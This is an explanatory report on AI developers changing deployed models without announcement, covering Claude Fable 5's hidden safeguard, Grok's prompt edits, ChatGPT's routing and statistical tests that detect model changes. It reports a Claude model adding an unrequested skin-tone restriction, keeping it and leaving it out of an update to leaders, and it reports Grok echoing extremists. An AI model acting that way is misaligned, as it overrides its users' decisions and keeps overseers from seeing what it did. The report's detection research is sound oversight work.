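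The changelog includes minor changes, so a policy of listing only important ones does not explain the omissions. On 17 April, the day after the length limit took effect, it recorded a fix to a message that had been overcounting emoji. It also sometimes includes changes to the model's instructions. An entry of 13 April describes a change to the prompt that tells Claude how to handle oversized results from outside tools. Anthropic may have regarded the length limit as part of preparing Claude Code for a new model.

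Anthropic says the length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", which it has not described. It has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more widely, roll out risky changes gradually, and explain product decisions on X and GitHub, but it has not promised to list each prompt change when it makes it.

The account also restates the assurance of September 2025 that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. Yet the company had knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers in return for speed. Both can be true only if changing a model's default settings does not count as degrading the model, a distinction unlikely to matter to a user who gets a worse answer.

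### The earlier changes behind the announcements

In all three accounts, the company announced that it had reversed a change. But only some of the changes it reversed or mentioned fit the pattern of a silent change followed by a public reversal.

| Earlier change | Deliberate or accidental | A correction? | Announced when made? | Time until the full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround for dropped tokens, December 2024 | Deliberate | Yes | No known notice | About nine months |
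| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Deliberate | Yes | Barely, in release notes | Eight days |
| Misrouted requests, August 2025 | Accidental | No | No | Six weeks |
| Corrupted output, August 2025 | Accidental | No | No | Three weeks |
| Rewrite of token sampling, August 2025 | Deliberate, but exposed a bug | Yes | No known notice | Three weeks |
| Lower default effort, March 2026 | Deliberate | No, made for speed | Yes | Seven weeks |
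| Clearing of old reasoning, March 2026 | Deliberate, but contained a bug | No, made for speed and cost | No | Four weeks |
| Length limit, April 2026 | Deliberate | Yes | No | One week |

Four of the eight cases were corrections, and none of the four was properly announced, as far as the published record shows. Anthropic properly announced one change, but it was not a correction. The two purely accidental faults belong in a separate category, because a company can't announce a fault before it knows about it. It is fairer to judge those by how quickly the company told people once it knew.

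Anthropic fixed the reasoning fault 13 days before telling anyone and withdrew the length limit three days before telling anyone, so both repairs were hidden corrections at first. Its notice of 9 September 2025 likewise came a week after it had reversed the change that corrupted output. Going by the dates, the GPT-4o rollback was visible, the return to high effort was visible to those who read the changelog, and most of the rest were hidden at first. A count based on headlines would instead show three visible corrections, one per account.

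We can't estimate from these cases how often developers leave corrections unannounced, because companies write such accounts when a change has gone badly wrong. One exception is the workaround of December 2024, which worked as Anthropic intended for eight months. The public learned of it only because removing it triggered a different fault.

In its best-known reversal, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, after users had posted historically inaccurate pictures. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The pause drew attention to a choice that most users hadn't known about. But Google had made that choice before releasing the feature, so it was not a hidden change to a system already in use.

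### Corrections announced without a public complaint

All three long accounts followed public complaints, but the shorter entries in changelogs are evidence that developers also disclose corrections without such pressure. In the autumn 2026 entries of the Claude Code changelog, Anthropic (2026) lists many changes to Claude's behaviour without citing any complaint.

One entry, from 6 November, concerns subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle part of a task. Anthropic had instructed Claude to do the work itself when safeguards stopped a subagent. It changed the instructions so that Claude would try again with a narrower request or tell the user. The correction has some bearing on safety, and the entry describes both the old behaviour and the new. According to an entry from 30 October, some requests flagged by safeguards would now go to another model instead of being refused.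 According to another from the same day, the guidance supplied to Claude now favours bars when a user asks for a pie chart.

Anthropic also announced the lower effort default in March, before anyone could have complained about it. It later made medium the default for a new model and stated this in the launch documentation, *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Neither decision was a correction, but the first had an obvious drawback, and the company could have made that change without announcing it.

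So the strong version of the claim is false, at least for Anthropic. The evidence better supports a weaker version, that complaints affect how much a developer explains. The unprompted entries are typically one sentence long and give no measured effect. Those of 30 October and 6 November don't show how many requests the changes affected or whether Anthropic had tested the results. The long accounts, which came after complaints, include causes, dates and some figures. OpenAI's two posts, published within a single week, differ in the same way, since the fuller one came after criticism of the first.

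Users may also have prompted more of the changes than the changelog shows. They can report problems privately through a command in Claude Code, and Anthropic says that such reports, along with examples posted online, helped it find the faults of April 2026. A few changelog entries from early 2026 include the number of a public bug report, but most give no origin. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed the subagent instruction on its own initiative or because a customer had written in about it.

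## Corrections that outsiders found or that only a document disclosed

Outsiders have found some unannounced changes, for example by reading a long safety document closely or by getting a chatbot to reveal its instructions. The developers then had to explain the changes, and outsiders could check some of the explanations much better than others.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the extra safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest models.

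Anthropic told users when a request triggered the cybersecurity, biology or distillation safeguards. In its apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and a notice named that model. In the API, the system refused the request by default and returned a reason.

Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. It wrote in Fable 5's original card that the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after the release.

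Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or altered weights, which a company can switch on for only some requests. Anthropic did not specify in the passage how much worse the answers would be. In a later part of the card, on the model's apparent welfare, Anthropic (2026) mentions that early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures. It reports that the model showed no more signs of distress with the launched version than without safeguards, but this does not measure how useful the answers were.

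Anthropic built the hidden safeguard into a new model, so it was not strictly a correction. It is relevant here because a developer could add the same mechanism to an existing model overnight, and because Anthropic was unusually frank about why a developer would want to hide such a safeguard.

The card ran to 319 pages. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, called the paragraph disclosing the safeguard buried, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places it on page 13, in the introduction. The card's executive summary names biology and cybersecurity as restricted areas but leaves out AI development. Someone who got a weakened answer would have had no reason to open the card, and in practice the disclosure reached only the few people who read such documents on the day they come out.

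Complaints spread within hours, and on Wednesday 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible. It posted a longer statement late that evening, California time. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised.

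### How much traffic the safeguard affected

In the original card, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison and Goldman both report the 0.03% figure. The rewritten passage in the revised card contains no traffic figure, and Anthropic lists no new estimate among its changes of 11 and 25 June. The only estimate is therefore Anthropic's own forecast, made before the public had used the model, and no one outside the company measured the share of traffic affected.

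The effect would also be uneven, which the figure doesn't show. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, as an AI laboratory well might, the share would be 3%. Nearly everyone else would get no weakened answers. Random probes from an ordinary account would almost never have triggered the safeguard, so a tester would have needed to ask about a subject it covered.

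The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on Twitter were confident that the true rate was much higher. They couldn't have known, because nothing in an answer showed whether the safeguard had changed it. Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives was just as hard to check, and hidden safeguards have this weakness however careful the developer is. If a visible filter wrongly blocks a biologist, she can complain, and the developer learns about the error. A researcher who gets a quietly weakened answer blames the model or herself, so the developer's estimate of the error rate goes uncorrected.

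### The case for hiding a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's reasons for using an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with few false positives.

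If a filter displays a notice when it blocks a request, someone who wants to get round it can reword the request until the notice disappears, and then knows which wording works. To compensate, the developer has to block a wide margin of similar requests, many of them innocent. If the filter gives no signal, the person can't tell whether the last attempt succeeded, so the developer can block little beyond what it wants to stop. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning and thinks the hidden version was the gentlest for users if one looks only at the outputs.

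Some evidence supports the claim that visible filters catch too much. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the release, and the question triggered a downgrade. The next day, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic warned that the switch to visible safeguards would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers, according to the copy of its full statement that frb1 posted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

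The argument for hiding the safeguard's trigger is weaker when applied to rival laboratories, its intended targets. Once Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, a rival laboratory knew to distrust Fable 5's answers about training systems. It could run the code, time it, and compare it with another model's code. A graduate student with the same question has less time and less to compare with, so hiding the trigger harms unsuspecting users far more than the added effort hinders determined evaders.

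Anthropic had also used safeguards without hiding them in cybersecurity and biology, where it feared direct and serious harm from misuse. It explains that robust visible safeguards take time and that it wanted to release the model quickly. That is an honest reason, but it means Anthropic used secrecy to launch earlier. It could have delayed the release or accepted a cruder visible filter, and within two days it chose the cruder filter.

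### The case against

The most direct objection to hidden corrections is that people cannot correct for a weakness they do not know about. A user who is told that Opus 4.8 has answered can rephrase, appeal, or go to another company, but one who unknowingly receives a subtly worse design for a training pipeline may build it. Understanding AI reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, quotes the full passage.

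The safeguard would also have affected academics who study how well AI models can do AI research, because they would have been testing Fable 5 on exactly the subjects that triggered it. Their results would have mixed the model's ability with Anthropic's handicap in unknown proportions. Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect most AI research, which may be true, but a scientist can't publish a measurement that depends on that assurance.

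Mowshowitz adds that a hidden safeguard also harms users it never affects. If 0.03% of requests get weakened answers but users worry about 3% of them, suspecting sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, the worry does more damage than the safeguard. He would prefer a visible filter that triggers ten times as often, because at worst the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

He also points out that every developer inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, because training shapes what a model will write about sex or violence. This weakens any claim that Anthropic did something no developer had come close to doing before. But that kind of training affects every user, so testers can measure its effects on anyone's copy of the model. A mechanism that identifies certain customers' requests and makes the answers worse can operate without changing the results of any public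 test.

Critics also raised commercial motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopolistic behaviour, according to Goldman. Anthropic's own explanation gave the critics some support. It gave the danger of speeding up other developers as its main reason, but it noted in the same passage that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company added national security as a reason after the reversal, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public earlier that month.

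None of this shows that the safety reason was a pretext. But a company worried about reckless rivals, one protecting its lead and one worried about China would all build much the same filter. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, proposed a way to tell these motives apart. A laboratory that wanted to slow frontier research, he argued, would stop using its own best model for it. Anthropic did not do that, and the card includes examples of its staff using Mythos 5 for AI research. Anthropic could answer that its safeguards are better than its rivals', as it claims in the card, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

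The switch to a visible fallback addresses only the complaint about secrecy. Howard's objection applies equally to the visible version, as does the complaint by Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, that the restriction would hamper people using AI to study cancer. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### How well Anthropic handled the reversal

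Hiding the safeguard was a mistake, as Anthropic has said. Disclosing it in the card was much better than saying nothing, since outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. Anthropic quickly reversed the decision and made the correction fully visible. Affected people now get a notice when it matters, and users can report a mistaken flag.

The revision of the card was less satisfactory because it removed details of the earlier safeguard. Anthropic records in the changelog that it replaced its description of that safeguard, and it kept a short account of it in the section on welfare. But the rewritten passage omits the three methods and the traffic estimate, and Anthropic also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier version. Readers who want the original wording now need a copy that someone else made. Quiroz-Gutierrez's own report already confuses the two safeguards,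 describing the original as defaulting to a less capable model. The new safeguard does this, but the original passage ruled it out.

Although users can see the new notices, they cannot see whether the reversal removed the old mechanism. Mowshowitz notes that some people doubt it did, and the only evidence they have of the removal is Anthropic's word.

### What fallbacks did to independent tests

The visible safeguards also caused problems for testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how several independent organisations tried to score a model that repeatedly passed questions to another model. All the figures below concern refusals and visible fallbacks, not the hidden safeguard. The Terminal-Bench figures come from Anthropic's card.

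| Test | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Score with Opus 4.8's answers included | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | About 8% of tasks | 64.9 | 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), run by Vals AI | Not given | 93.18% | 55.56% if refusals count as failures |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Not given | 75.14% | 74.92% if refusals count as failures |
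| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% of tasks | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming) | 20.9% of trials | 84.3% | 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 |

The choice of scoring rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond but made almost no difference on the overall Vals Index. A single headline score is therefore a poor guide to what a particular customer will get, because a chemist and an accountant are in effect using different products. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 because of the fallbacks.

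Even a visible fallback was not always easy to see. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. Through the API they got a plain refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests at all because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

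Still, these evaluators could publish two scores, or separate the models' answers, because the system recorded each intervention, which the hidden safeguard would not have done. On a broad test the error would have been tiny, because Anthropic expected the safeguard to act rarely. On a test made up of tasks such as designing a training pipeline, it might have affected most of the questions, and the evaluators would have reported the weakened answers as Fable 5's best work. This would have most misled testers of automated AI research, whose results matter most to the debate about the pace of AI.

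### Grok's system prompt

Outsiders had to find the changes to Grok themselves. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. In 2025 its instructions caused three public disputes in six months.

The first came in February, when users turned on the setting that displays Grok 3's reasoning and asked it who spread the most misinformation. In the reasoning, they found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed that the line had been in the system prompt. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out.

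xAI did not try to stop people from extracting the prompt, so outsiders could see that the line had been there and was later removed. They could not check who had written it or whether a manager had approved it. Babuschkin presented the readable prompt as a sign of openness, and it was one. But xAI did not tell users about the change when it made it, so this was a hidden correction, though an easy one to discover.

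On 14 May users could see that Grok had changed without extracting its prompt, because it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people on X who had asked about baseball or software. The next day xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to require review of changes and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

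This explanation was harder to test than February's. xAI did not name the person or publish the offending text, and the prompts it then put on GitHub did not contain that text. Outsiders could confirm only that the replies had started and stopped at times that roughly matched xAI's account. It is also unclear whether the change should count as xAI's own. If an employee acted against the company's rules, xAI did not decide on the change, although it was responsible for a system in which one person could make it without review.

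By July, outsiders could use the published prompts to track changes to Grok. Early that month, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, and readers of the GitHub files saw a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and removed the instruction, and anyone could see the removal in the file's history.

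On 12 July, xAI blamed the posts on an update to code that ran before the bot's model, rather than on the line that outsiders would naturally have suspected. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that Grok had copied extremists as a result. As far as outsiders could tell, these instructions were not in the public files. xAI's explanation is plausible, since it quotes the instructions and they fit the behaviour. But if it is right, the published prompt was incomplete, and even a careful comparison of its versions would not have revealed the cause.

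*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a New York Times investigation from September 2025, compared Grok's answers across versions of its instructions. The reporters asked Grok 41 political questions written by researchers at the University of Chicago. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them, particularly on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. This is stronger evidence than alarming screenshots, because the questions stayed the same and the reporters did not choose them for their results. The mixed outcome suggests that editing a prompt is an imprecise way to change a model's politics. However, the comparison can't show what xAI intended, and a test of the published prompts would have missed anything xAI added elsewhere.

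That month, users also found that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. The system prompt they extracted contained no instruction to do this, though many had assumed that xAI had given one. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should look for its maker's. The searches were therefore apparently a habit of the model rather than a hidden correction. xAI then corrected this habit by changing the prompt to discourage it.

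### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

In late September 2025, paying ChatGPT users who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that its replies became more guarded when they wrote about something emotional, then returned to normal a message or two later. Some users inspected the data that the website exchanged with OpenAI's servers and reported that certain replies carried the name of another model, gpt-5-chat-safety. They complained that quite mild remarks could trigger the switch.

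Within days, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could move a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 made for such cases. The routing applied to each message separately, and the switch was temporary. He said users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

On 2 September, OpenAI had written that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. Users who called the policy a complete secret were therefore wrong. But the post gave no start date, and acute distress is a narrower category than the sensitive and emotional topics that Turley described. The people affected got no notice when the change took effect and mostly learned of it from one another, so this was a hidden correction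 with an earlier public warning.

The users' evidence was unusually good, because a model name in the server's data is much harder to dismiss than an impression of a colder tone. It established that another model was answering, but neither it nor Turley's confirmation showed how often this happened, which words triggered it, or whether the replacement gave people in distress better help. OpenAI had a serious reason for routing the messages, since a model inclined to flatter can do real harm to someone in a crisis. That reason does not justify failing to tell users about the switch. A notice might upset a distressed person or prompt them to reword the message, which is a milder version of Anthropic's argument about probing, but OpenAI did not rely on this argument publicly.

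### When a suspected intervention may be a mistake

People who know that developers sometimes hide interventions may suspect one when a model does something strange. According to Mint, Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude in November 2026 of secretly rewriting his company's code. An audit that Keeper ran with Google's Gemini 4 Neon had found that its matching system disregarded members' stated skin-tone preferences. Kozloski said that unauthorised changes had affected the preferences of about 6.5% of members. He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimated members' IQ.

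He published some evidence for the first accusation. It included a change to the live code, co-authored by Claude Opus 5.5, that made skin tone a protected field. It also included a test in which a preference disappeared even though a member had marked it as very important. He had not released the logs for the IQ model, but he offered to show his evidence to independent researchers by sharing his screen.

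Keeper pieced together a timeline from session logs, work messages and code history. On 20 October, Keeper's head of machine learning asked for members' ethnicities to go into the model. About half an hour later, a subagent working as a critic extended an existing restriction to cover skin tone. On 22 October, Claude noted internally that the restriction would stay unless the team lead approved a change. It then left skin tone out of a short update meant for the company's leaders. That evening, it reportedly told the engineer that its approach was to keep members' skin-tone preferences.

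Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that some of these reports looked like "overcaution". He said that Claude can stick too closely to rules it has set for itself during a long task, and that several models do this. He denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work and advised users to ask Claude to review and remove those rules.

The published facts fit Arbus's explanation fairly well. A restriction already existed, a subagent widened it soon after someone raised ethnicity, and the rule persisted, as one would expect of a cautious model that had lost track of what its users wanted. The omission from the update is more troubling because it kept the people in charge from learning of the rule, but a summary can omit things for innocent reasons. The message to the engineer also contradicts the code, which looks more like confusion than a plan. Anthropic has disclosed no safeguard that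 covers matchmaking.

Keeper still had no way to rule out a hidden intervention. Consider what it would have seen under each explanation:

- If Anthropic had a hidden safeguard against sorting people by race, the code would ignore skin tone.
- If Anthropic had trained the model to be wary of protected characteristics, without aiming at any customer, the code would ignore skin tone.
- If the model had simply made up a rule and clung to it, the code would ignore skin tone.

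Counting Keeper's complaint as a hidden correction would treat an accusation as an established case. Only a safeguard added after release would qualify. General wariness from training would be part of the product, and a self-imposed rule would be the model's own error.

Keeper could narrow down the cause by repeating the task with and without Claude's earlier notes. If the restriction appears only when Claude can read the notes, they are the likely cause. If it also appears in fresh sessions, either training or a safeguard is responsible, and repeating the task again won't show which. The customer's logs would help, but they record only what the model wrote, so they wouldn't reveal a steering vector or altered weights. The audit is also limited. An AI model reviewing another's code can find that a preference is missing, but it is guessing at the motive when it calls the omission sabotage.

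Anthropic is better placed to know, because it can look up whether any safeguard acted on Keeper's requests. Arbus wrote that Anthropic was not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work, but this denial is harder to accept because in June, five months earlier, the company had released a model designed to give some customers worse help without telling them. It quickly withdrew that design and apologised, and nothing suggests that it used anything similar on Keeper. But a company that had hidden a safeguard would have issued much the same denial, and Keeper cannot inspect the record that would settle the matter.

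## How well outsiders can detect a change: controlled tests

Keeper could not look inside Claude to find out whether Anthropic had intervened, but anyone can send a system the same questions at two different times and compare the answers. Researchers have turned this comparison into a statistical test. They measure how well different versions of the test work by deliberately altering some models, so that they know which ones have changed.

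### Comparing two sets of answers

An AI system can answer the same question differently in March and April even if nobody has changed it, because its software chooses tokens at random. Asking once each month is therefore not enough to detect a change. The model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how the software turns these scores into probabilities. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0 it should always choose the token with the highest score.

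Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch can slightly affect the rounding in each calculation. Successive requests may also reach different chips. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the log probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

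OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to some API answers, a code that identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months, always using the same prompt, account and settings. Even the most stable name, a dated GPT-4o snapshot, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of its answers. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new code does not necessarily mean different answers. A test that treated every new configuration as a change would raise alarms almost constantly.

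Testers therefore compare how often different answers occur. A chatbot might recommend a pharmacist in seven of ten answers in March and in four of ten in April. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a tester can shuffle all 20 answers together and deal them into two groups of ten. A gap of three or more occurs in 37% of all possible deals, so these answers are very weak evidence of a change. With counts of 70 of 100 and 40 of 100, a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 deals. This procedure is called a permutation test, and the 37% is its p-value.

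The tester chooses in advance how small the p-value must be to count as a detection. With a threshold of 5%, 5% of tests on an unchanged system will raise a false alarm, so hourly testing would produce about 438 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but also lowers the test's power, the chance that it detects a real change.

The tester also needs the March answers. Anyone who starts collecting answers after the first complaints has nothing to compare them with, unless the developer still serves the old version.

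### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares complete pieces of text. In the main experiments, a model and an altered version of it continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time. The researchers collected an average of ten continuations per fragment from each version.

For any two continuations of the same fragment, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

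D = (average matches within the first set) + (average matches within the second set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

If the sets come from the same system, all three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. If continuations instead share 12 tokens on average within the first set, 14 within the second and only 10 between the sets, D is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. Statisticians call this kind of measure a maximum mean discrepancy. The tester gets a p-value by shuffling the two sets together, as in the pharmacist example. With access to the original model, the tester can also draw many pairs of sets from it and see how large D gets by chance.

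Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models with rounded weights and on models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output. The median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test was much weaker when the weights had only been rounded from 32 bits to 16. The test compares tokens position by position, so D can be zero even when two systems differ.

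The result for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is more relevant to corrections. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia fragments. The test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the code. So a developer who retrains a model to fix one behaviour will probably change its answers on other subjects too, which gives outsiders a chance to notice.

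Testers can do more if they have their own copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from the tester's copy, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test requires a trusted copy, so it works for openly released models but not for ChatGPT or Claude.

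### Testing for a change in one behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test for a change in one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. This suits someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has become ruder but doesn't care whether it now writes "but" more often than "however". The tester sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, uses a program to score each answer from 0 to 1 for the chosen behaviour, and looks for a shift in the scores. For a closed service, the tester would need to have saved the old version's answers.

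The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, after each pair of answers, multiplies it by

(1 + f(old score) − f(new score)) / e^ε.

f is a small neural network that learns from earlier rounds to tell old scores from new ones, and ε is the amount of change the tester will tolerate. If ε is zero and f gives 0.3 for the old score and 0.1 for the new one, the tester's dollar becomes $1.20. If the values are reversed, it becomes 80 cents. When the model hasn't changed, these two results are equally likely, so the tester gains nothing on average. A fair game like this turns $1 into $20 at most one time in 20, so declaring a change only at $20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The tester would reach $20 after 17 rounds in a row that each increased the money by 20%.

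The guaranteed limit on false alarms holds however often an auditor checks the running total, so the auditor can check after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 samples each, and it detected more heavily altered versions sooner. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

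In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks such as translation and coding. Toxicity rose each time, and at low tolerances the test flagged all five models in every run. One of them became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer could therefore cause such a shift unintentionally, and the test would flag it like a deliberate one.

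This method finds changes only in the behaviour the tester has thought to score. Some important behaviours, such as deception, are hard to score from a question and an answer. Richter and colleagues also say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes that may not appear in general testing.

### Tracking log probabilities

Hundreds of long answers are expensive to collect every hour. The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only a single token at a time, provided the service also returns log probabilities. It works as follows:

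1. Send a very short prompt, such as "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this, for example ten times.
2. Do the same later.
3. For each token, average its log probability in the earlier replies and in the later ones. If a reply leaves out a token that appears in others, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
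5. Shuffle the earlier and later replies together many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original.

Suppose only two tokens appear. The first token's average log probability falls from −0.50 to −0.62, and the second's rises from −1.80 to −1.76. S is then (0.12 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.08. If the shuffled values rarely exceed 0.03, the system has probably changed.

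The method is sensitive because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities even for unrelated prompts. If a token's probability falls from 71% to 70%, a tester who sees only text would need more than 30,000 answers each from before and after the change to have a good chance of noticing. Log probabilities can show the shift in a handful of replies if the background variation is smaller than the shift.

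Most services don't return log probabilities, however. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, and only 23% returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

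### Prompts with two tied answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for "border inputs", which are prompts where the model gives two possible first tokens nearly identical scores.

At low temperature, the software nearly always picks the token with the highest score, even when its lead is small. With two tokens in contention, the leader's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/temperature)). Suppose two tokens are tied and an update gives one of them a lead of 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and nobody would notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%, so a system that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

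For most prompts, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. If one token leads by 2, an extra 0.01 makes no difference, because at low temperature the software picks that token practically every time before and after the update. The paper proves a general version of this for very small changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if one token leads and grows without limit if two or more are tied, for almost every possible change to the weights.

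The researchers found many exact ties, although in theory these should almost never occur. They attribute them to rounding and to the variation in serving described above. To find ties, they send short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and at each later check they send each prompt three more times.

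Three answers to a single prompt would be weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match by luck a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand, so the combined evidence is much stronger.

The researchers tried up to 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one tie on 73% of the endpoints. With more prompts, and with reasoning models included, the figure reached 78%. They had mostly chosen cheap endpoints, so the rate for the most expensive models could be different. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token. Other models with hidden reasoning will present the same problem.

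### The TinyChange experiment

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 variants of each. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, and others with LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. For other variants, they deleted weights (pruning) or added random noise to them.

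They then compared each original with itself 1,000 times and each variant with its original 1,000 times. The baselines were Model Equality Testing and a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, on which a change in accuracy would indicate a change in the model.

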